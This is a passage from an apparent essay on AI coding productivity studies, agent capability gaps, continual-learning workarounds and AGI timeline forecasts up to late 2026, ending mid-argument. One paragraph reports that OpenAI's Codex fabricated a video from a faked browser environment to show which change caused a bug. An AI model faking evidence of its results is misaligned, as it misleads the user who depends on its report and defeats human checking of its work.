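Developers often said the AI didn't know what they knew about the project. One compared it to a new contributor who makes edits in the wrong place. Another knew an odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it, but found this kind of knowledge very hard to explain to the model. AI also slowed developers down more on tasks they considered themselves expert in and on tasks they could do from memory.

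However, that pattern would appear even if the AI had detailed information about the project. An expert doing a familiar task is fast without help, so an assistant has less time to save. The trial compared developers working with AI to similar developers working without it, so a slowdown could reflect either a weak assistant or unusually skilled developers.

The jsdom maintainer's account points to a different problem. He had an agent write many small tests, and it ignored conventions visible in neighboring files, such as putting a link to the reported bug at the top. Once he refined his instructions enough, it produced three or four tests in a row that needed no changes. Then it would go wrong in some bizarre way, perhaps because the session had become too long, and he had to start a new one and paste the instructions in again.

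On another task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro kept adding a numerical constant that wasn't in the relevant web standard. Older parts of the standard have such constants, and the model generated long arguments that this one belonged there too.

In these cases the information was written down, but some of it was hard for the agent to reach because the editor did not convert web pages into a form the model could easily read. A better tool could fix that. At other times the model had the information and still followed habits from its training, as the agents did with Karpathy's nanochat. Only having to paste in the same corrections again clearly resembles a lack of continual learning.

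### New users and difficult projects

The second explanation is that the developers hadn't learned to use the tools. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor. METR gave them some training, and the jsdom maintainer thought that was enough. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. The slowdown also remained when METR left out each developer's first eight tasks with AI, and it did not shrink over the first 50 hours with Cursor.

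The exception was one developer with more than 50 hours of experience, who was faster with AI. The tools may take much longer to master than a short trial allows, or this developer may just have been unusual or have become slower at working without AI.

There is better evidence that the projects made the AI less useful. Earlier experiments had found that AI cut the time for programming tasks by 21% to 56%, but they used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server from scratch. METR's participants were changing old, complicated code under strict standards. They still found AI helpful on unfamiliar work. One estimated that it saved him three hours the first time he used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes. METR said its result was compatible with large speedups on small new projects, and it did not present its developers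 as typical.

The trial also gives little direct evidence about whether agents can work alone. Developers used Cursor's agent features on 55% of the AI tasks, but they directed the agent and checked its results. An assistant that could never finish a job alone can still help by doing the easiest parts. An agent that takes twice as long as its user can also be valuable if it works while the user does something else. METR's separate test of an agent on 18 tasks from the trial is more relevant to agents meant to work like employees. None of the work METR reviewed in that test was acceptable without changes.

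### The follow-up

Testing the fourth explanation, that the models of early 2025 were too weak, required another experiment. METR started one in August 2025, when programmers had more capable agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The results appeared in February 2026, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) warned in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that these results did not reliably show the effect of AI.

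METR (2026) had data on more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The 47 new developers came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. As before, each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI use.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
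| Ten who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR describes the second result as "a speedup of -18%", meaning that tasks took 18% less time with AI. A task that took a returning developer 100 minutes without AI would take about 82 minutes with it. Both new intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI had no effect.

If we treat the estimates from the first trial and from the returning developers as independent, the difference between them is a little over twice its standard error, which chance alone would rarely produce. But the developers and tasks were not all the same, and by the time of the follow-up many programmers were refusing to work without AI.

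These refusals probably made the measured speedup too small. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 100 minutes without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others. AI saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks on which AI helps, the remaining six take 550 minutes with AI and 600 without, so the measured saving is only about 8%.

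In the follow-up, between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part, and METR thinks it lost those who expected the most from AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

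METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made doing a tedious task by hand less worthwhile. It thought higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, but the lower pay probably contributed.

The bias depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most, and in the first trial their judgment of AI had been poor. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, suggests that they had some idea which tasks these were. The estimated speedup was 6% across all tasks and 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a substantial saving. Holding back such tasks would therefore have lowered the average, although a 12% speedup is still far smaller than cutting 20 hours to two.

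METR thought the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates. But the estimates aren't a strict lower limit, because developers who did other work while an agent was running found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that developers were probably getting more benefit from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much more.

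The follow-up fits the view that the first result was specific to early models. The returning developers had years of experience with their projects, and the new models still lacked their unwritten knowledge, yet the estimated slowdown had disappeared. Better models and agents are one possible reason, but the developers also had months more practice. The new developers had a smaller estimated gain than the returning ones, even though some of them worked on smaller and newer projects. This is the opposite of what we would expect if difficult projects were the main obstacle, though the intervals overlap too much to rule that out.

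### Measuring the gain when people won't work without AI

One alternative is to ask people how much AI helps. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers. The median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question, and made them three times as fast. For March 2025, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. Participants in METR's first trial, which was under way that month, were also convinced that AI was helping.

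METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between how fast developers felt they worked and how fast they actually worked, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed, on two or more questions, that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. It could see the resulting work in only two cases, and was confident that both people had overstated the gain.

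Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up tasks can overstate its benefit, because people take on extra tasks when AI makes them faster. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard that the project hardly needs because it now takes far less time. METR (2026) worked through a case in which AI cuts the time for the tasks people bring to it by 80%. Under a standard economic assumption, total output rises by only about 17%, and METR thought even that was probably too high.

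A METR researcher used a language model to read 5,305 Claude Code sessions from January 2026 by seven METR staff and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work (METR, 2026). The estimated time without AI was between 1.5 and 13 times the time the staff had spent. The researcher treated these figures as a rough upper limit on the true productivity gain, since the model tended to overestimate human times and people don't use Claude Code all day. Someone who works four times as fast during four hours of coding and then spends four hours in meetings gets 2.5 times as much done overall.

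The person with the largest time saving ran more than two agents at once on average. METR's first trial mostly measured people working on one task at a time, so it may have missed an important way to save time.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot experiment that avoids refusals by giving every participant AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training an existing model). METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

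This suggests that newer models can help people considerably more than older ones, but it doesn't show how fast the participants would have been without AI. Their performance can also be measured by time, so the result may not carry over to messier work.

### More code than finished software

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted). It did not limit spending on commercial AI tools, so conditions were unusually favorable.

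The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Part of this increase may have had nothing to do with AI. The researchers therefore compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate was a 46% increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started to use AI, and kept rising with further use. In month-by-month estimates, it had roughly doubled after nine months.

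This is some evidence that METR's first developers were too new to the tools. But Anthropic released three major models during the study, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the new models from those of practice. Another possible explanation is that productive developers use AI more.

Adopting AI also raised output more in newer projects, by 44% in those the company had started since 2022 and by 12% in older ones. The 12% rise was too small to distinguish from no effect. Newer projects also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the whole reason, but the pattern fits METR's slowdown on old and complicated projects better than the follow-up's results did.

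The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company also did not have to reverse a larger share of changes. But the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The reversal rate doesn't capture problems that nobody has noticed yet, so the study is better evidence of faster coding than of unchanged quality.

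In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI through to finished products. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The table shows developers' output after they adopted each of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work independently.

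| Measure | Output relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized trial. But the gains shrink so much between code and releases that an error in the early figures would be unlikely to remove the pattern. Data from four app marketplaces show a similar pattern. More new apps appeared in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any.

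These figures also show the risk of measuring progress in lines of code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. If the code had become wordier or less useful, the gain would be smaller.

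Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still have to do after the code exists, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. AI-written code is a poor substitute for this work, so more code soon stops helping. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. For one stage of production, with equal weight on both inputs, this gives:

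Y = ((C^−3 + H^−3) / 2)^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished output, C is the amount of code and H is the human work that follows, all starting at 1. If AI doubles C and H stays the same, Y rises by 21%. Even an unlimited amount of code raises Y by only 26%, so a very large gain in coding can produce a modest gain in releases. The equal weights are illustrative, and the full model has several such stages.

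Human review may take so long because firms have not yet reorganized it, as the deployment view suggests, or because the AI's work needs a lot of checking. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found signs of the second reason in data from 718 firms. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes also took longer to review but did not go through more rounds of revision. A shortage of reviewers seems to have been the larger problem there, and the company dealt with it mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing.

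## Whether the gaps named in 2025 had closed by late 2026

In October 2025 Karpathy called coding agents "net unhelpful" for nanochat. In November he still did about 80% of his programming by hand and gave agents the other 20%, but in December the proportions were reversed, according to a post covered in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In a post of 26 February 2026, reproduced in Willison (2026), he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He mentioned "a number of asterisks", and credited the change to better quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity.

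### What Karpathy took back

Karpathy took back only his judgment of coding agents, although The Decoder described this as a complete reversal. His new example, in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, was a dashboard for analyzing video. He described what he wanted in English, and the agent worked for 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into and delivered a finished program. He said that three months earlier the job would have taken him a weekend.

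A dashboard is conventional software, the kind that agents already handled best in October, so this example does not test his complaint about unusual code. In the post about his new habits, he also described faults much like those he had found in October. He said that models still wrote 1,000 lines where 100 would do, built on wrong assumptions without checking them, and did not ask when they were confused. He advised people whose code matters to "watch them like a hawk", but he now thought the benefits far outweighed the faults.

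Karpathy did not say that agents had become employees. In February he wrote that they still needed a person's "high-level direction, judgement, taste, oversight, iteration, and hints and ideas". A manager would hope to give a new hire less of this help as they settled in. In a talk that spring, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he said he felt he was becoming a bottleneck because he still had to know what was worth building and how to direct his agents.

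On 19 May Karpathy announced that he was joining Anthropic, which sells coding agents, to work on pre-training, the large training runs that give Claude its core knowledge (Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026)). He made all of these statements before he took the job.

### Operating a computer

Of the gaps on Karpathy's list, computer use has the clearest record of improvement. A model had matched human performance on OSWorld-Verified by March 2026. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and the best system at 90.2%.

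A newer version, OSWorld 2.0, leaves more room for improvement. Some of its published results come from runs that allowed an agent 500 steps per task, whereas Fable 5 had 100 on the older test. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* lists Claude Opus 4.7, from earlier in the year, at 39.8%, though the settings were not identical.

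These scores give partial credit, so they overstate how well an agent can work alone. An agent that updates nine customer records correctly and gets the tenth wrong has done most of the task, but somebody still has to find the bad record. Steel.dev, which tracks the published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when only fully completed tasks count. Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading for that run, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The gap was even larger for an agent from the company Simular, which scored 73.0% with partial credit and 28.25% without it.

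OpenAI says Astra can fill out online forms, update customer records and organize a calendar, which is close to what Weil promised for 2025. Fortune (2026) called the demonstration for reporters "seamless, albeit staged". On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists as a test of professional work, Astra scored 41.4%, up from 18.1% for Sol. By late 2026, agents could operate a computer, and did so better than most people on short tasks, but they still left more than half of the longer tasks incomplete in at least one respect.

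### Images, sound and video

Karpathy had also said that agents were not multimodal enough. Earlier Claude models could play Pokémon only with a complex set of helper programs that gave them maps and information about the game's state. In June 2026, Anthropic showed Fable 5 finishing *Pokémon FireRed* from screenshots alone.

Vision also improved on more practical tasks. METR had found that agents were bad at computer use partly because they perceived the screen poorly. On ScreenSpot-Pro, which asks a model to locate items on the crowded screens of professional software, OpenAI's score rose from 76.9% with Sol to 92.7% with Astra. On a test of transcribing printed sheet music for string quartets, its score rose from 0.19 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect.

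Most of this evidence concerns still images. Video still requires a lot of computation because an hour of it takes up about a million tokens, as Patel estimates in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay from June 2026. An agent editing a film from ten hours of footage would have to process ten million tokens before making its first cut.

### Problems that nobody had solved

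Karpathy thought that models relied too heavily on examples they remembered, and doubted that they could do original research. The mathematics of 2026 is the best evidence against him. In one of the results OpenAI published with Astra, the system helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. The best bound had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced it to 240. Astra also improved part of a bound on unusually large gaps between primes that nobody had improved for more than 80 years.

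In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that its new model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. The model also took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to rewrite it so that a computer can check every step. A model can't have memorized a proof that did not exist, so these results rule out the idea that current models can only repeat solutions they have seen. But people have written down the methods of mathematics in great detail, and wrong steps can be caught, so success there is weaker evidence of ability in work whose methods nobody has recorded.

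The ARC-AGI-3 test comes closer to that kind of novelty, because it places a model in small game-like environments it has not seen before and counts the actions it needs. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, according to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9%. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that the same model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. OpenAI used its own harness, which changes two settings, and said the changes were not aimed at ARC-AGI-3.

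Even the lower score is about twice the 30.2% that OpenAI lists for Claude Opus 5. But the harness alone made a difference of 37 points, so a low score may not mean that a capability is missing. If only the first harness had existed, Astra would have seemed to lack an ability that it apparently had.

The same models still made mistakes that a sensible person would not. In the spring, Karpathy gave the example of a question about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Models recommended walking, although the car has to get there too. He blamed the unevenness on reinforcement learning, which improves whatever a laboratory can check. Anthropic's testers found similar unevenness in expert work. In an exercise with teams of biologists, Claude Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but it cited papers of only shallow relevance and overrated the novelty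 of small variations on existing work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company describing these as "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". A model that can prove a new theorem but can't tell which results are new would need supervision.

### Staying on task

METR's longest measured time horizon had passed 16 hours by May 2026, and the companies' descriptions suggest that this is because newer models stay on task better. OpenAI says earlier models sometimes took a user's mid-task message as a new goal and lost track of the original request, whereas Astra adds the new requirement to the old ones. Anthropic says Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens.

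Models also became better at finding things in long inputs. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long text. With inputs of about 500,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol 73.8%. But retrieving a fact on request is easier than noticing that it matters, so this test covers only part of what coherence requires.

An agent can also pursue a task persistently and dishonestly. In mid-2025 the programmer Dan Luu asked OpenAI's Codex which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex produced a video in which the feature worked before a certain change and failed after it. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu describes repeating the test by hand and finding that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to fake the result.

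Luu went on to use agents much more, relying mainly on automatic tests instead of human reading to check their code. The method comes from Luu's years at a chip company, where about 1,000 machines generated and ran tests day and night for some 40 engineers, and nobody reviewed code by default. Most software firms have nothing like this, so the same agent may be usable at one firm and too risky at another. Karpathy, who had given the best-known account of what models lacked, made a related point in early 2026 that fits the deployment view. He said that the models' intelligence suddenly felt well ahead of the tools, integrations and organizational processes around it.

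### Substitutes for learning on the job

Fortune (2025) quoted Karpathy's complaint about agents: "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." By late 2026 users often could, because the software around the model stored what they told it. Developers use five main substitutes for continual learning.

The simplest way to keep a model from forgetting is to give it an input long enough to hold everything that has happened on the job. This takes a lot of computer memory. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel calculated for Llama 3, a million-token input needs about 320 gigabytes for a single user, and a recording of one eight-hour day, at a million tokens an hour, needs about 2.6 terabytes. Newer designs need less, but the total still grows with every day worked.

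The second is compaction, the developers' name for summarizing a session when the input is full. If each summary keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, fewer than half are left after seven successive summaries (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). Yue's email agent lost the instruction to wait in a single compaction.

A third substitute is notes that the agent keeps in files and rereads. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental Codex feature that combines notes with search. The agent carries its notes from one context window to the next without compressing them each time, and it can search earlier windows for a requirement or test result missing from its notes. This directly addresses the weakness of compaction, provided that the agent searches when it needs to.

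An agent can also divide the work among sub-agents, which are additional copies of a model. Each starts with an empty input, does one part and returns only the result, so the main agent's input fills more slowly. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 delegates without being instructed to. Anything a sub-agent learns but leaves out of its result is lost.

Finally, a company can retrain often, adding its users' successful sessions to the training data and releasing a slightly better model, perhaps every month. In *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, nathom accepts that this could produce very powerful coding agents but denies that it is continual learning. Everyone gets the same new model, and one user's correction doesn't affect the weights until the next release, if it affects them at all.

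### Research on changing the weights during use

Some products do update a model from use. Patel writes that Cursor's autocomplete model learns from more than 400 million requests a day, but it learns only which edits programmers accept. As of June 2026, he knew of no model that learned different things for different users, because one person's sessions contain too little data for gradient descent. People learn from far fewer examples. Models can too within a session, but not when they learn by updating their weights.

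The method that Patel found most promising is on-policy self-distillation, which uses a model that has been through a long session to teach a copy that hasn't. It works roughly as follows:

1. The copy without the session record, called the student, attempts a task.
2. The same model with the record in its input, called the teacher, goes over the student's answer and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token.
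3. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities move toward the teacher's.

At each token, training compares these two quantities:

student: P(next token | task, answer so far)

teacher: P(next token | session record, task, answer so far)

Suppose a video editor tells the model during a session that clips should never open with a question. The teacher might give such an opening a 2% chance and the student 30%. Enough training lowers the student's probability until it avoids these openings without having the record of the session or learning to recite the conversation.

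The method avoids two of Karpathy's complaints about reinforcement learning. It compares probabilities at every token instead of applying one grade to the whole attempt, and it needs no program to check the result. But the student may make an early mistake and continue down a path the teacher would never have taken, where the teacher's probabilities are of little use. Patel mentions a proposed fix in which the teacher rewrites the answer from the mistake onward. The student also can't learn more than the teacher picked up from the session. Patel says the method ought to work, but cites no product that uses it.

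He called a second, more speculative idea "dreaming". After a day's work, the model would build a simulation of what it had seen and practice there at length. He cited EfficientZero, a program that can probably beat a human novice after two hours with a new Atari game, because it plays dozens of simulated games for every real step. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game. Sutton and Javed would object more strongly, since they called synthetic data "a big mistake" on the Sequoia Capital podcast. They hold that the world is so much more complex than any simulator that an agent has to keep learning from the world itself.

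Commercial work has also started. Engram's founders, Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, giving the model as much knowledge of the firm as an employee has after several years (Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*).

### Whether the substitutes are enough

Patel describes an argument he disagrees with, that models may be able to learn on the job without changing their weights. Employers often say that a new hire is not worth the salary for six months, which seems to show that learning on the job is essential. But a model might get the same benefit if six months of experience fit into its input and it learned well from that input. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* lists Amodei among those more hopeful that the problem will be solved, and Sutskever and Patel among those who see a major bottleneck.

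*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that favors memory files and documentation, distinguishes having the right information from being more capable. It concedes that with such methods, real gains in intelligence come only with the next model. Notes are clearly adequate for information, such as Yue's instruction to wait or the reason an odd line of code has to stay.

There is some evidence that a model can build up new skills by passing itself notes, contrary to the objection Patel illustrated with his saxophone students. Anthropic had Fable 5 play the card game *Slay the Spire* and let it keep notes in files between games. The notes improved its play three times as much as they improved that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. This suggests that models get better at using notes as they improve, a possibility Patel had raised with Karpathy.

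But the lessons of a card game, such as which cards work well together, are easy to put into words. Learning the saxophone is much harder to describe, and an editor's sense of what Patel likes is probably somewhere in between. The substitutes therefore seem to provide continual learning where a worker could write down what the job has taught them, and to work around its absence in other jobs. Nobody knows how much office work is of each kind, because the published tests last hours or days and no one has reported how an agent with good notes compares with a new employee after six months.

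Patel gives another reason to want learning in the weights, which holds even if notes work. He estimates that laboratories use 30 to 50% of their computing power to serve users, and that the models learn almost nothing from this work. Anything a model discovers in one office stays in that office's files. This argument doesn't show that an agent needs learning in the weights to do one job well.

### What changed in method

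If more training of the same kind closed the gaps, that counts against the claim that agents needed a new idea, whereas a decisive new technique would support it. It is hard to tell from the public record which happened. The Decoder connects Karpathy's change of view with the release of Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, but his posts describe what the models could do, not how the companies trained them. OpenAI attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which would describe almost any model since 2024. Mowshowitz found no meaningful difference between the training section of Anthropic's report on Claude 5.2 and those of its earlier reports, but Anthropic may still have done something new without disclosing it.

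The evidence that more use of existing methods closed the gaps is strongest for computer use. Patel argued in June that computer use had lagged because a task has to be "grindable" as well as verifiable. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming problem in identical sandboxes, but they can't all practice checking out on Amazon, which would detect and block them. Developers can instead build imitations of common websites and programs. This is laborious, but it takes less work as models learn to write the imitations themselves. In December 2025 Patel had described a supply chain of companies building such practice environments for web browsers and Excel. OpenAI says that it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", which sounds like the same approach. Patel's premise that computer use lagged was somewhat out of date, since a model had matched people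 on OSWorld-Verified three months before he called progress slow. But if laboratories did improve computer use this way, they did it with existing methods and more practice environments.

Part of the gain on long tasks came from outside the model. Notes, searchable history and sub-agents became everyday features after early 2025, and none of them changes how a network learns. Someone defending Karpathy could call them the new ideas he said were needed, but their success would also count against his belief that models need something like sleep.

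The general rise in ability, including the proofs, is the hardest to explain from outside the laboratories. They may have made one or two of the algorithmic changes that Karpathy expected without announcing them, or they may have achieved the same improvement with more computing power. A laboratory could find out by training a model with the methods of early 2025 and the computing budget of 2026, but none has published such a comparison.

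Another year of larger training runs did not produce a product that keeps learning from each user separately by updating its weights. This could mean that continual learning needs a new idea, or that the substitutes were good enough that companies had little reason to risk a model that changes after they have tested it.

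## How forecasts moved, and how far the evidence should move them

Several well-known forecasters brought their dates forward in November 2026, even though released models still lacked continual learning. They did so largely in response to one report, METR's study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Their dates don't directly show whether current methods lack something agents need, because each forecaster was predicting a different event, and a person can expect an event soon while believing it will take a new method.

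### From AI 2027 to the summer of 2026

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at virtually all intellectual work) during 2027. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that they had thought 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but that their medians, the dates by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario was published, and the team kept the earlier date partly because changing it would have been annoying.

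In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A large part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding, so the later dates were not simply a response to agents' poor performance in 2025.

The group's later forecasts refer to three milestones:

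- **Automated Coder:** a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

By April 2026 forecasts were moving earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. After seeing METR's revised tasks and results for newer models, they estimated that time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.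 He based this change on judgment, not measurement, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Progress was still slower than in the group's own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that figure to about 75% in July. At 65%, the events the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

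In August the group moved its forecast dates only slightly earlier, but it changed its methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows how long a horizon an AI would need to qualify as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

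Ajeya Cotra's forecast was easier to check. On 14 January 2026 she gave a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year, and a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. By March she considered this far too low and guessed it would be over 100 hours. Of 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably.

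Cotra's view of full automation moved much less. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would do all AI research without any people by the end of 2026. Other forecasters told her this seemed high, but after Opus 4.6 she again thought it was about right. She also suspected that METR would struggle to build tasks long enough to test her revised time-horizon forecast, and in May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Her original time-horizon forecast was probably too low, but the revised one is hard to grade.

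### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

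METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the measure Naam used. The table gives the estimates Bot Mutiny reports.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
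| Range across other ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

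METR guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought that causes other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

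Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR added that much of the hidden evidence was open to several plausible interpretations, so it might not settle the matter. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the released models alone could instead fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise the old rate of progress. The case for continuing acceleration depends on models that Anthropic has not released.

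The index also measures the kind of work that suits reinforcement learning best. A doubled pace on well-specified tasks is strong evidence that Anthropic's methods were still producing gains, but we can infer little from it about whether an agent could learn an editor's job.

### How forecasters responded

Five days later, the AI Futures Project published its response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of anyone on the team, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

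They took METR's report to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That fits simple arithmetic, since 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's main estimate is about 0.7. In their own model, the chance of reaching 1.7 by November 2026 had been under 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings.

To get new dates, they kept only the simulated futures in which AI had reached that speedup on time. In those futures, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The team has not worked out why its model was wrong, and a model that gave such a low probability to what has already happened is unreliable for predicting the next year. The result also depends on which estimate in METR's range is used. If the 1.4 that METR found for all developers is the better estimate, AI's contribution is only about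 1.3. That is within the speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 that, according to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts in December 2025 largely because it expected less help from AI in the years before full automation. It shortened them in November 2026 because METR found that AI was helping more. Neither revision depended much on whether an agent could run a shop or do a company's taxes.

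Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out what a doubled pace would imply for the researchers themselves. She had not seen the redacted evidence. Her argument has four steps:

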